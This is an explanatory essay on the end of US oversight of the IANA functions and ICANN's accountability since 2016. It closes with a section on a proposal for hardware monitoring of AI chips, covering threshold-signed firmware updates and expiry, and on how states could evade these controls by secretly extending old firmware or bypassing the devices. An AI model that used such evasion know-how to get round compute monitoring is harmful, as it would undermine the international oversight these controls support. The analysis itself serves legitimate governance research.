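None of this would stop a particular change to the root zone. If ICANN wrongly told Verisign to delete .se, the community could remove the board some weeks later, but .se would already be gone. NTIA could have stopped the deletion beforehand, but only if it had noticed a problem with a request that ICANN had certified as correct. The new powers give ICANN's directors a stronger reason to behave well in general, but they are a poor substitute for requiring outside approval of every change.

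### Writing the proposal, 2014 to 2016

NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to give up its role, and asked ICANN to coordinate the drafting of a transition plan. The plan had to keep the DNS secure and stable, satisfy IANA's users, keep the internet open and support what NTIA called the "multistakeholder model", in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make decisions together. NTIA would not accept a replacement led by governments.

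A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities asked for three proposals, one for each type of IANA work. The standards engineers and the address registries finished theirs in January 2015. Both already had agreements with ICANN and set their own policies, so they mainly had to remove NTIA's role from the arrangements.

Domain names were harder because ICANN both oversaw the policy and did the IANA work. The names group had 19 members, and another 115 people took part in its discussions. It first proposed that a new company, Contract Co., take NTIA's place and hold the contract with ICANN. After heavy criticism, the group considered four models, two that put oversight outside ICANN and two that kept it inside. The Congressional Research Service describes the eventual plan as a mixture of the two approaches, in which the operator, PTI, would be a separate company supervised by ICANN.

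That choice made ICANN's accountability much more important. An outside company holding the contract could have replaced ICANN for doing a bad job, but with ICANN holding the contract itself, people needed another way to discipline it. The names group therefore made its proposal conditional on new community powers, which a different working group was still designing. NTIA also insisted that both the proposal and the powers be settled before it would leave.

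The accountability group published three drafts of its proposal in 2015 and a final version in February 2016. It separated changes that had to be made or firmly promised before the transition from those that could wait. On 29 February, the names group confirmed that the final proposal met its conditions. Most of ICANN's constituent groups approved it, while the governments said only that they did not object to sending it to the board.

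ICANN submitted the combined plan on 10 March 2016, and NTIA accepted it on 9 June. By then, according to Strickling, participants had spent more than 26,000 working hours on it and held over 600 meetings and calls. NTIA had hoped to end its oversight role in September 2015 but had to extend the contract by a year.

### What stayed the same

ICANN is still a California corporation, and its bylaws require its main office to be in Los Angeles County. The Empowered Community also exists under California law, so moving ICANN abroad would undermine the community's ability to enforce its powers.

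Verisign kept its role, now under a commercial contract with ICANN, and the key ceremonies carried on as before.

The US government also kept its cooperative agreement with Verisign. NTIA released the company from its root zone duties, but the agreement still covers .com. Verisign's *2025 Proxy Statement, 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that NTIA and Verisign renewed it in 2024 for another six years.

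## The argument over ending United States oversight, 2014 to 2016

When NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to give up its role, it also ruled out being replaced by governments or an intergovernmental organisation, the arrangement some other countries wanted. It supported this condition by citing resolutions of Congress, one of which had passed both houses unanimously in 2012 (Strickling, 2016).

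Despite the condition, some American conservatives thought the plan would give foreign governments more power. People in other countries objected that ICANN would still be under American law.

### Snowden and the timing

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began leaking evidence that the agency monitored internet traffic on a huge scale. The IANA contract had nothing to do with this surveillance, because the root zone file is public and approving changes to it didn't let NTIA see anyone's email. But other governments had long disliked America's special role in running the internet, and the leaks gave them a stronger reason to object.

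In October 2013, the leaders of ICANN, the IETF and other technical organisations met in Montevideo. They criticised the surveillance and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", as the Congressional Research Service reports. NTIA made its announcement five months later. The Internet Commerce Association's *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* (2014), written for investors in domain names, expected the announcement to add to the attention the Montevideo meeting had drawn to the subject.

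NTIA's announcement says that ICANN had matured, that more countries now supported the multistakeholder model, and that the government had always meant its role to be temporary. It doesn't mention Snowden. Good evidence supports the claim that the role was meant to be temporary. Becky Burr, a former NTIA official, negotiated the 1998 amendment that first required the root zone's operator to get government approval for changes. In her Senate testimony, *Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016), she explains that the amendment also provided for transferring that power to a new corporation, which turned out to be ICANN.

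A 1998 plan explains why NTIA wanted to give up its oversight role, but not why it waited until 2014 to say so. The timing was partly due to ICANN's contract, which was due to end in September 2015, and people needed time to write a proposal. The 2013 Snowden leaks probably added some urgency, although that is a guess based on the order of events.

Opponents of the transition thought the Snowden scandal would win support for countries that wanted intergovernmental control, so they considered it a bad time to end the United States' role as a backstop.

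### The case for letting go

NTIA argued that it was giving up very little. Strickling called NTIA's role in reviewing root zone changes "largely clerical" and said the contract was too narrow to protect free speech online. He replied to the charge that Russia or China could censor the global internet after the transition by saying that nobody had offered "even a plausible scenario" for how.

Keeping the contract, however, caused diplomatic problems, because some governments had used it to justify demands that the UN or its telecommunications agency, the ITU, take over the DNS. At a 2012 ITU conference in Dubai, 89 countries backed a resolution to give the agency a larger role in internet matters, and the United States was in the minority. Strickling said that almost 30 of the 89 had since shown support for multistakeholder management by joining the consensus of ICANN's Governmental Advisory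 Committee on the transition plan, though the committee had said only that it did not object to sending the plan to ICANN's board.

Supporters also warned that a delay would look like a broken promise. "Do not give a gift to Russia and other authoritarian nations", Strickling told senators, according to CircleID's *US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing Held on IANA Transition* (2016). Michael Chertoff, a former Homeland Security secretary, had made the same point in June. Many technology companies and civil liberties groups also wanted the transition to go ahead on time.

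### The case for keeping the contract

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, led the opposition. He and Sean Duffy, a congressman, made their case in *Obama Should Not Put Free Speech on Internet at Risk* (Cruz and Duffy, 2016). The First Amendment stops the US government from censoring people but does not apply to private organisations such as ICANN. ICANN decides who runs each top-level domain and on what terms, so it could write speech rules into its agreements with registries. If it tried that while under contract, "the government could simply take the contract away". Without the contract, they argued, the United States would be powerless.

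They also spotted a weakness in NTIA's diplomatic argument. The administration said the transition would placate countries that wanted more influence over the internet, but also that it would give them no more influence. If the second claim was true, it was unclear why China, Russia or Iran would be satisfied. Strickling answered that NTIA had never expected to win over authoritarian governments and cared about "what the rest of the world thinks". This is reasonable, but it makes the benefit of the transition depend on the opinions of undecided countries, which are hard to measure.

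A more concrete worry was control of .mil and .gov, the domains of the American military and government. In June 2016, ICANN promised NTIA in a letter that it would not reassign them without NTIA's written approval. Schaefer and Rosenzweig (2016), in *Government Blesses ICANN Transition*, thought a letter was not enough because business partners put serious matters in a contract. NTIA replied that no contract had ever covered the two domains and that ICANN's existing policies protected them.

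### The case for a two-year trial

*ICANN Transition Is Premature* (Szoka, Schaefer and Rosenzweig, 2016) supported the transition in principle but asked for an extension. Berin Szóka was at TechFreedom, a libertarian group, and Brett Schaefer was at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank where Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, was a visiting fellow. Rosenzweig had taken part in ICANN's work on the plan for more than two years, and the final version included some of his suggestions.

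In his testimony, *Protecting Internet Freedom*, Rosenzweig (2016) called the transition "a leap in the dark". He wanted NTIA to keep its contract for two years while the new rules operated, or at least to have some way to reassert its role. Five Republican senators, including Marco Rubio, had made a similar proposal. There was also a precedent from ICANN's own board, which had said in 2015 that if the community chose an earlier version of the accountability plan, it might be prudent to delay the transition until ICANN had experience of running it.

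NTIA objected that the community's new powers were a last resort and could be tested properly only if ICANN failed badly within two years. Schaefer and Rosenzweig replied that the community could still practise on routine matters, such as consulting on budgets and approving or opposing bylaw changes.

They were right about that, and NTIA could have extended the contract as far as September 2019. But critics feared that ICANN would misbehave once nobody could take its contract away, and neither side stressed that NTIA could still have done so during a trial. Two years without trouble would have shown that the procedures worked, but would have revealed very little about how ICANN would act without NTIA.

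### The case that too much would stay American

Supporters of intergovernmental control argued that the arrangement was unequal, because the whole world uses the root zone but one government had a say over it that no other had. In 2014, UN officials welcomed NTIA's announcement as a major step towards "multilateral Internet governance", according to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014), even though NTIA had just ruled out an intergovernmental replacement. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, wanted a multistakeholder system instead, but agreed that one government's role had worried people for more than a decade.

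Rosenzweig describes a compromise that the French Senate proposed. ICANN would become a "World ICANN" with international legal status, modelled on the Red Cross, so that neither a single country's law nor a majority vote of governments would control it. ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, had told the French Senate in 2014 that the board had authorised him to start creating a parallel international structure, perhaps in Switzerland.

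The final plan kept ICANN in California. To reassure Congress, Strickling stressed that the new accountability rules relied "at \[their\] core" on California law, but this reliance bothered people who considered the change cosmetic. American courts would have the same power over ICANN as before, including the power to decide whether it had to hand over a country's domain. Victims of terrorism had asked American judges to make ICANN hand over Iran's domain, .ir, to pay damages that Iran owed them. An appeals court refused in August 2016, partly because it feared for the stability of the internet.

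The critics were right that much of American power would survive, but "cosmetic" was too strong because NTIA was giving up its authority to approve changes and choose the operator. Rosenzweig, who belonged to an ICANN group on jurisdiction, reported that representatives of several countries were arguing in September 2016 that the group could consider moving ICANN's place of incorporation from California. Burr expected the group to deal mainly with which country's law and courts would apply to ICANN's contracts. Any move would also need the community's consent.

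### Two spending bans and a third attempt

Congress had never passed a law telling NTIA to oversee the DNS, so NTIA did not obviously need a new law to stop. Congress did control its budget. For two years it forbade NTIA to spend money to "relinquish" its responsibility for the root zone and the IANA functions:

| Fiscal year | What Congress did | When the ban ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Banned the spending | 30 September 2015 |
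| 2016 | Repeated the ban, but stated that it would not apply in fiscal year 2017 | 30 September 2016 |
| 2017 | A House committee approved another ban, but the temporary funding law left it out | No ban |

The contract was due to run out at midnight on 30 September 2016, just as the second ban ended. NTIA could then end its oversight by letting the contract expire.

A separate bill, the DOTCOM Act, would have given Congress 30 legislative days to examine the final plan before the contract could lapse. The House passed it by 378 votes to 25 in June 2015, but the Senate did not. Cruz's bill went further and would have required Congress to pass a law authorising the transition.

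The two sides also disagreed about what the bans covered. Schaefer and Rosenzweig argued that NTIA had already broken the law by paying for a 172-page assessment of the plan and hiring a Harvard research centre to review part of it. NTIA said the bans allowed it to study the transition but not to carry it out.

Cruz used this at a three-and-a-half-hour Senate hearing he chaired on 14 September 2016, where he warned that NTIA's staff risked up to two years in prison. According to Domain Name Wire, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the panel, compared NTIA to someone who may not construct a building without permission but can still evaluate the plans. Coons read "relinquish" more naturally, and other parts of Congress had asked NTIA to review the proposal and report on it. *‘High Noon’ Showdown Hearing In US Over Internet Control* (Ermert, 2016) suggested that Cruz's threats might have come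 too late.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had given two legal opinions on 12 September. It thought the root zone file was unlikely to be government property, which mattered because the Constitution lets only Congress dispose of such property. *Domain name not resolved*, a guide to the debate from the think tank R Street, reports that the office also thought NTIA could use money from its 2016 budget to give up its role.

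Cruz then tried to add a ban to the bill to fund the government after 30 September, but Congress passed the bill without it on 28 September.

### The Galveston lawsuit

That same day, the Republican attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued NTIA in federal court in Galveston, Texas. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016) asked the judge to stop the contract from lapsing. The states said that NTIA was giving away government property without Congress's permission and leaving online speech to ICANN's "unchecked control". They also noted that their own websites used .gov and would become unreachable under their existing names if ICANN deleted the domain.

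The government responded on 30 September, the day of the hearing. NTIA's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2016) called the contract "largely symbolic" and complained that the states' case was full of "coulds" and "mays". The states had known about the plan for months and had sued less than 48 hours before the deadline. But the brief also said that a court order extending the contract could "risk permanently destabilizing international confidence in the transition". The contract could be symbolic and extending it could still do this damage if foreign governments cared about the symbol, but the government was also speculating about what other people might do.

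Judge George Hanks refused the states' request that day, and the contract expired at midnight. To win an emergency order, the states had to show that they would probably win the case, that they faced irreparable harm, that this harm outweighed the harm to the government, and that the order would not damage the public interest. In his written order a few days later, Hanks found that they had shown none of these, as Murphy (2016) reports in *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed*. The states had offered their lawyers' statements and hearsay instead of evidence. Hanks added that any past harm from ICANN had occurred under the same oversight the states wanted to keep.

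The states clearly lost, but on narrow grounds. Hanks decided that they had not proved an imminent injury, so the ruling did not establish that ICANN would be accountable without NTIA.

### How real NTIA's power was

The evidence favored NTIA's account of its daily work. It had never refused a change to the root zone and did not review whether changes were wise. It also had no authority over what people published on websites. The root zone lists .com but not the millions of names under it, so the contract could do little to protect speech.

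Opponents of the transition had the better evidence that the contract as a whole was more than clerical. ICANN needed the contract to run the IANA functions, and NTIA could award it to another organization. Even supporters of the transition admitted that this power mattered. NetChoice (2016), a trade association of internet businesses, told a House committee that NTIA and most stakeholders saw the contract as "a broader accountability framework for ICANN". The community also spent two years designing new checks on ICANN, which it would probably not have done if the contract had not been a check itself.

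NTIA's lawyers also overstated their case on .gov when they told the court that the contract gave the states no protection against ICANN acting alone. Verisign could not change the root zone without NTIA's authorisation, so NTIA could have refused to let ICANN delete .gov. ICANN, a California corporation, was very unlikely to try to delete the US government's domain, but the opponents were right that the transition would remove one barrier to it.

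### Whether an unused power deters

Supporters of the transition often treated NTIA's perfect record of approvals as proof that its power did not matter. Cruz and Duffy argued instead that ICANN had not tried censorship because it "would never get away with" it under the contract.

Their logic is sound. Suppose ICANN could gain *g* from some abuse, would lose *L* if NTIA took the contract away, and thinks NTIA would do so with probability *q*. It has reason to behave if

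*q* × *L* > *g*.

If losing the contract would harm ICANN 100 times as much as the abuse would benefit it, even a 2% chance of losing it is enough to deter the abuse, and NTIA never has to act. But NTIA would also never have to act if ICANN had no wish to misbehave. A record of no refusals therefore doesn't show whether the threat of losing the contract restrained ICANN.

Better evidence comes from two cases in which NTIA showed that it might act or ICANN came under government pressure. In one, NTIA opened the 2012 contract to other bidders. The four states described this as a threat not to renew, and it at least showed that ICANN could not take the contract for granted.

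The other case was .xxx, a domain for pornography. After ICANN authorised it, the Commerce Department pressed ICANN's chief executive to reverse the decision, according to Milton Mueller's account, as summarised by R Street. An independent review later upheld the domain. Mueller, who had helped write the 2007 plan for several root keys, concluded that the government had used its oversight several times to limit internet freedom and never to protect it.

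Cruz's side was right that an unused power can deter. It had some evidence that the government had real influence over ICANN, but no evidence that this influence protected free speech, and the .xxx dispute suggests the opposite. A power to punish ICANN discourages whatever the people holding it dislike, which may be something other than censorship.

Hanks's remark about past harms also weakens the deterrence argument slightly. It shows that the contract did not prevent every abuse the states complained of, though there might have been more without it.

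### Whether the step could be undone

Cruz and Duffy warned that the United States could never recover its role once it had given it up. The opponents had much the better case on this question, because NTIA could extend an existing contract by itself but would need ICANN to agree to a new one after the contract lapsed. The Commerce Department seems to have recognised this difference, since on 31 August it sent ICANN a letter preserving its option to extend the contract for a year in case something got in the way of the transition.

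Congress could still have passed a law to regulate ICANN, since ICANN was staying in California. But the law would have imposed government control on a body that the United States had just publicly said should be free of it. It would probably have caused more anger abroad than the old contract did.

NTIA had no real interest in making the transition reversible, because a promise to give up oversight would mean little if NTIA could take it back. Kristian Stout, of the International Center for Law and Economics, suggested a "clawback provision" that would let NTIA change its mind. This would have made mistakes easier to correct, but it would also have given other governments a good reason to say that nothing had changed.

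The administration's best reply was that waiting could also do lasting diplomatic damage, by encouraging some countries to build separate national networks. Respectable experts shared this prediction, but there was little evidence that a delay of one or two years would have that effect, whereas the legal loss from the transition was certain.

### Who would check ICANN

Mueller raised this problem on the day of the announcement. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) quotes his comment that ICANN wanted autonomy "like all organizations" and that the internet community would need "countervailing forces" to restrain it. The community addressed this need with powers to reject ICANN's budgets and remove its directors.

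NTIA could fairly say that these powers were broader than its own, and it had asked a panel of corporate governance experts to review them. The working group that designed them had tested them on paper against 37 possible crises, including bankruptcy and a takeover by one interest group. Burr added that if ICANN broke its new rule against regulating content, people could challenge it before independent reviewers, whose decisions would be binding.

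Rosenzweig doubted that the community would use its powers. He thought it would face too many procedural hurdles, and he saw "practical and cultural reasons" why it would not stand up to ICANN's board and staff. He warned that if it did not, ICANN could become "an unregulated monopoly".

He was also right that governments would gain some formal power, which NTIA tended to play down. Their committee could now vote on whether to remove ICANN's board. The board would also need 60% of its votes, rather than a simple majority, to reject advice on which the governments all agreed. With 16 voting directors, this was a small change, from nine votes to ten. The United States could also block such advice, since a single objection would break the governments' consensus. But Rosenzweig pointed out that this veto did not extend to the committee's votes on using the community's powers, because a majority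 of its members could change the rules for those votes.

NTIA had better evidence than the sceptics about what the community would be allowed to do, but a weaker case that the community would do it. ICANN had made the new bylaws conditional on the end of the contract, so nobody could point to a case in which the community had used its powers against ICANN.

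## How the arrangement has held up since 2016

ICANN has coordinated the root zone for ten years without a US government contract. Some of the worst fears of 2016 have not come true. Russia and China have not taken over ICANN, and .gov and .mil still work. Governments that pressed ICANN for a particular decision have had mixed results. ICANN refused Ukraine, which had no legal power over it, but did what California asked.

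### Ukraine's request to remove .ru

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. He asked ICANN to do three things:

- revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and the old Soviet domain .su, permanently or temporarily
- help to revoke the certificates that let browsers make secure connections to websites under those domains
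- shut down four root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

Fedorov planned to ask RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw its Russian members' internet addresses as well. He argued that propaganda websites had made Russia's crimes possible and that Russian attacks were disrupting Ukraine's networks. He hoped users would look for reliable information under other domains.

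Removing the three domains would have been technically easy. PTI would have asked Verisign to delete a few lines for each, and nobody would have needed the root key. Resolvers can store the addresses of a top-level domain's servers for up to two days, so Russian websites and email addresses would have become unreachable gradually.

Marby refused the request on 2 March, in a reply that Neylon (2022) quotes much of in *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*. Marby wrote that ICANN acts on requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and that its policies do not let it disconnect a country's domain unilaterally. He said that letting one country make such requests about another would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. He added that ICANN's mission did not include sanctions, "regardless of the provocations", and that other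 organisations issue the certificates.

His answer about the root servers was weaker. He said independent operators maintain them, but the address Fedorov gave for all four belongs to the root server ICANN itself runs. Shutting down those four would still have had almost no effect, because Russian resolvers could have used other copies.

### Neutrality and its critics

Milton Mueller supported economic sanctions on Russia but called this request "misguided and dangerous" in CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022). He argued that the community would lose its role in making policy if two executives could delete a country's domain on their own authority. Ukrainian networks could already block any Russian addresses they considered a threat. He was more open to a slower approach in which the community considered changing its rules so that someone else could take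 over .ru, but he expected managers of other countries' domains to resist rules that might later threaten them.

Two days after Marby's reply, those managers' own council, the ccNSO Council (2022), said it was crucial to stay neutral in wars and political disputes.

Some participants in ICANN's user community found this hard to accept. *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation's access* (Prykhodko, 2022) quotes a message from Antony Van Couvering: "Neutrality as a response to murder is not neutral". Oksana Prykhodko, writing from Kyiv during the bombing, complained that neither ICANN nor RIPE NCC had given Ukraine's digital infrastructure any real support.

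A third group wanted more precise sanctions. Murphy (2022), in *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains*, counted 36 signatories to an open letter, *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022), including a serving ICANN director, ICANN's first president and the Czech crypto officer Ondřej Filip. The signatories opposed removing .ru from the root zone because it would mostly hurt Russian-speaking civilians, while military networks probably didn't depend on foreign DNS servers. They also rejected removing only the signature that authenticates .ru's key, because that would make it easier for criminals to impersonate Russian banks.

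The letter warned that a country whose domain disappeared would probably set up its own root, and that others might follow. Copying the root zone and putting .ru back would be simple. Validating resolvers would reject the altered copy, but Russian operators could install a new trust anchor or switch validation off.

Instead, the signatories proposed a shared list of Russian military and propaganda sites, which network operators could choose to block the way they already block spam. The people who run networks and resolvers would have kept the decision, and they could have blocked one website without losing a whole country's domain.

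ICANN followed its rules when it refused Ukraine's request to delete .ru, and refusing was fairly easy because Ukraine could not punish it. The end of NTIA's contract probably also helped. Under the pre-2016 arrangement, Verisign would have needed NTIA's authorisation to delete .ru, so the decision would have looked like an American one while the United States was arming Ukraine.

### The attempt to sell .org

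Two years earlier, ICANN had faced a government that could punish it. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access and open standards, agreed to sell Public Interest Registry (PIR), the nonprofit that runs .org. The buyer was Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. Under the terms described in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the Internet Society would receive a $1 billion endowment, and PIR would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. More than 10.5 million names were registered under .org, many of them by charities. PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to the sale, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.

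California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, subpoenaed ICANN on 23 January 2020. The Address Supporting Organization, one of the five members of the Empowered Community, also tried to obtain documents about the .org sale, using its right to inspect ICANN's records. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*, ICANN replied that its accounts and minutes contained nothing on the subject and invited a narrower request.

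Becerra (2020) told ICANN on 15 April, in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". His office supervises Californian charities and can investigate whether they follow their founding documents. ICANN's articles commit it to the global public interest in a stable internet. Becerra argued that the sale put that stability at risk, because little was known about Ethos and because PIR might struggle with the debt. He also criticised ICANN for removing price limits on .org names in 2019, after receiving more than 3,000 comments against the change and six in favour. He promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits.

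ICANN's board had planned to decide on 17 April. According to Domain Name Wire's *ICANN's attorney general problem* (2020), ICANN abruptly dropped the item and agreed with the parties to extend the deadline to 4 May. On 30 April the board refused consent.

The board said Becerra's letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome", and it had several other reasons. PIR would have taken on the debt for the benefit of the Internet Society and investors. Ethos had never run a registry, and PIR's own board would have had to approve the members of a proposed council to protect .org's users. But the board also cited Becerra's continuing investigation and his threat of action in support of its decision. CircleID's *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital* (2020) reports that Andrew Sullivan, head of the Internet Society, complained that ICANN had taken too long and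 overreached.

ICANN's board might have refused anyway, since 824 nonprofits and several members of Congress had already objected. But approval became much riskier once Becerra, the attorney general responsible for enforcing ICANN's charter, said it required a refusal. Many charities welcomed his intervention. A future attorney general could try to use the same authority for a less popular cause, perhaps over a country's domain, and foreign governments have no equivalent authority.

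### American sanctions

Federal sanctions law also gives the US government power over ICANN. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can bar American companies from serving particular people or whole countries without a licence. Because ICANN is a Californian corporation, it may need a licence to deal with a registry or an applicant in a sanctioned country. It has told applicants for new top-level domains that it has obtained such licences in the past, but that the government could refuse one.

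Some members of ICANN's working group on jurisdiction had hoped it would consider moving ICANN out of California, but the group finished in 2018 without recommending a move. It asked ICANN to do its best to get licences for otherwise qualified applicants, and to look into a general licence for its routine transactions.

Marby told Ukraine that ICANN does not impose sanctions, but ICANN would have to obey any American sanctions that applied to the .ru registry. Companies may also do more than the law clearly requires. Cogent, a large internet backbone provider, cut off its Russian customers on 4 March 2022, citing the invasion and US sanctions. Access Now, a digital rights group, published a letter asking the US Treasury for a general licence to protect ordinary people's access to online services in Russia.

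Moving ICANN abroad would only change whose sanctions it had to follow. RIPE NCC, for example, is based in the Netherlands and must follow European Union sanctions.

### Two petitions and no second supporter

The Empowered Community has apparently never rejected a budget or removed a director, and nobody petitioned against IANA's budget in 2025 or 2026. The community has a working formal process for approving bylaw changes, but it has come close to confronting the board only twice, and neither attempt got past an early stage.

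ICANN's bylaws require a community team to review its accountability and transparency every five years. The third review ended in 2020. In May 2025, the board postponed the fourth indefinitely so that ICANN could first reconsider its whole review system. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, explains that one reason was that volunteers with day jobs were spending a great deal of time reviewing ICANN while some recommendations from the previous review were still outstanding.

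In June 2025, ALAC, which represents ordinary users, petitioned for the community to challenge the postponement. It needed one other participant to support the petition within 21 days, and none did. The country-code group shared ALAC's concern about the delays but thought the review system needed a pause, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*. ALAC's chair, Jonathan Zuck, accepted the result but told ICANN he was worried about the precedent (Zuck (2025), in *Follow up to ALAC Empowered Community appeal*).

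In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw amendment that allowed three kinds of review to remain suspended. ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last. It objected that the board was changing the rules after missing the deadlines, and accused ICANN of prioritizing new top-level domains that would bring in money.

ALAC petitioned to have the amendment rejected. The address registries consulted their communities and received no views in favour, and the country-code group also declined to support the petition. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that the attempt ended on 9 June without a second supporter.

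This partly confirms Rosenzweig's prediction that the community would rarely stand up to the board. The other groups were not necessarily timid, since the country-code group had a reasonable objection to ALAC's remedy in 2025. But the postponed reviews were among the safeguards promised in ICANN's bylaws when NTIA left, and the board suspended them without the community reaching a formal vote. A long delay gives people no obvious moment to act, unlike an attempt to delete .gov.

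### Good service and another UN review

Recent reviews of PTI's performance have been favorable. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Initial Report* (2025) found that PTI "operates reliably, efficiently", and a draft from a month earlier reported no areas of deficient performance. The Customer Standing Committee's *CSC Findings of IANA Naming Function Performance Report* (2025) puts PTI's score for September 2025 at 98.4%. PTI missed one target, for a type of technical check, and the committee was satisfied with its explanation. CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* (2026) reports that a separate committee found IANA's work on internet addresses also met expectations that year.

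These are good results for the daily work. The reviewers mainly checked whether PTI processes requests properly, which it already did when NTIA was in charge.

Governments had another chance to demand more control in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which included the 2005 meeting in Tunis. The review kept the principle that governments, companies, civil society and technical experts should all have a role in internet governance. It also gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion meeting. The forum cannot give ICANN orders, and the review did not transfer any of ICANN's functions to the UN.

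NTIA hoped for this outcome, though it is hard to say how much the transition contributed to it. Many governments had supported the existing model before 2016, and those that disliked it could focus on controlling networks at home.

### How much a quiet decade proves

Ten years is a short time to measure a rare risk. If the chance of a hostile takeover were *p* every year, and the years were independent, the chance of ten years without one would be (1 − *p*)^10. That is about 60% for an annual risk of 5%, and nearly 6% for an annual risk of 25%. The clean record therefore makes very high risks unlikely, but it isn't enough evidence to tell a safe arrangement from one with a 5% chance of failing each year.

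The arrangement may also have held because no one seriously challenged it. There is no public evidence that a strong power has seriously tried to take over the root zone since 2016, and there would be little to gain from doing so. The root zone file is public, so operators would quickly notice a missing country domain and could restore it on their own resolvers. A government that wants to censor its citizens can do so more easily through its own internet providers. The United States has the most legal power over ICANN, but it also has many companies that depend on a single, trusted root.

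The .org registry was a more tempting target because its buyer could hope to profit from it for years without breaking anything. The community protested loudly and had some influence on the board, but California's attorney general was the only outsider known to have backed an objection with a legal threat, and that office's authority over ICANN long predated the transition.

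## A proposal for states to sign updates to AI monitoring hardware jointly

Under a 2025 proposal for monitoring AI chips, each state would keep its own signing key at home, and the monitoring devices would reject any update that too few states had signed. No single operator could bypass this requirement, whereas PTI can use the root key without the volunteers' consent in an emergency.

James Petrie and Onni Aarne call the idea flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. They wrote three reports on it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the hardware and the update mechanism. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers who would sign and how the signers might cheat or blackmail one another.

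### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. A flexHEG would add a much simpler chip, called the guarantee processor, to monitor the data going into and out of the AI chip. It could, for example, sign a statement that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without disclosing the model or the data. It could also block computations that broke the rules.

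A secure enclosure would surround both chips. The simplest kind would only show that someone had opened it. A stronger kind would permanently disable the AI chip if opened, perhaps with a surge of voltage or a small charge of reactive material on the chip's surface.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest running a language model on the device to search its logs for disguised workloads. Later versions of the model could recheck old logs, as Cankaya proposes for inspector agents. A flexHEG of this kind would be fairly close to a shared AI inspector, and whoever controlled its updates would have much the same power as someone who controlled the inspector's.

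### How a device would check an update

The technical report gives a short program for checking an update to the device's firmware, its built-in software. The device holds a list of *n* authorised signers and their public keys, and needs valid signatures from *k* of them:

1. It calculates the hash of the new firmware.
2. It goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any from a party that is not on the list and any repeats from the same party.
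3. It checks each remaining signature against that party's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

The threshold is built into the device that receives the update, so a state can sign or refuse from its own territory. Unlike the two methods used for the root key, this doesn't require splitting a key into shares or having anyone travel to a safe to help switch on an HSM.

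Different updates could need different numbers of signatures. A simple majority might be enough to adjust a setting within an agreed range, while replacing the whole system might take a supermajority. An update could also change the list of signers or the signature threshold. That would help if a state lost its key or a new state joined, but it would also be the most dangerous kind of update, because if three signatures out of five were enough, any three states could remove the other two.

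The program checks only who approved a file. The signers may still be unable to tell what an AI model inside the file will do.

### Why updates expire

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, all approvers sign every update. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and smaller states could share a seat.

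Unanimity protects each approver from the others. Without it, several states could agree on a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by a rival, or threaten such a rule to make the leading AI developer share its technology. The drawback is that the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Agreement also takes longer as the number of approvers grows, which is a problem when the technology changes quickly.

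Expiry forces owners to install new versions. Without it, a state that disliked a rule could keep the old firmware. The device has a clock, and the AI chip locks if the deadline passes without an update or an extension. Old approvals expire on their own, like the root zone's 21-day signatures, so nobody has to withdraw them. Aarne and Petrie would start with lifetimes of perhaps a month, while bugs are still common, and lengthen them later.

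The technical report describes another way to force updates, in which each chip needs a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest firmware still allowed. The licence could arrive by any channel, so the chip would not need an internet connection. A state with a fresh three-month licence could still ignore a new firmware requirement for three months.

But expiry would also let any approver shut down every monitored AI chip in the world by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could use this threat to extract concessions. The threat would be most serious from a state that had secretly found a way to bypass the devices on its own chips, because those chips would keep working after everyone else's had locked. If a majority could extend the current version, no single state would have this power.

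### Signing two versions at once

Extensions make it possible to cheat. Suppose new evidence of a danger leads all the approvers to sign a stricter version. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old version and uses it in some of its data centres. The devices there cannot detect that the stricter version exists. One state can do this alone if an extension needs only one signature.

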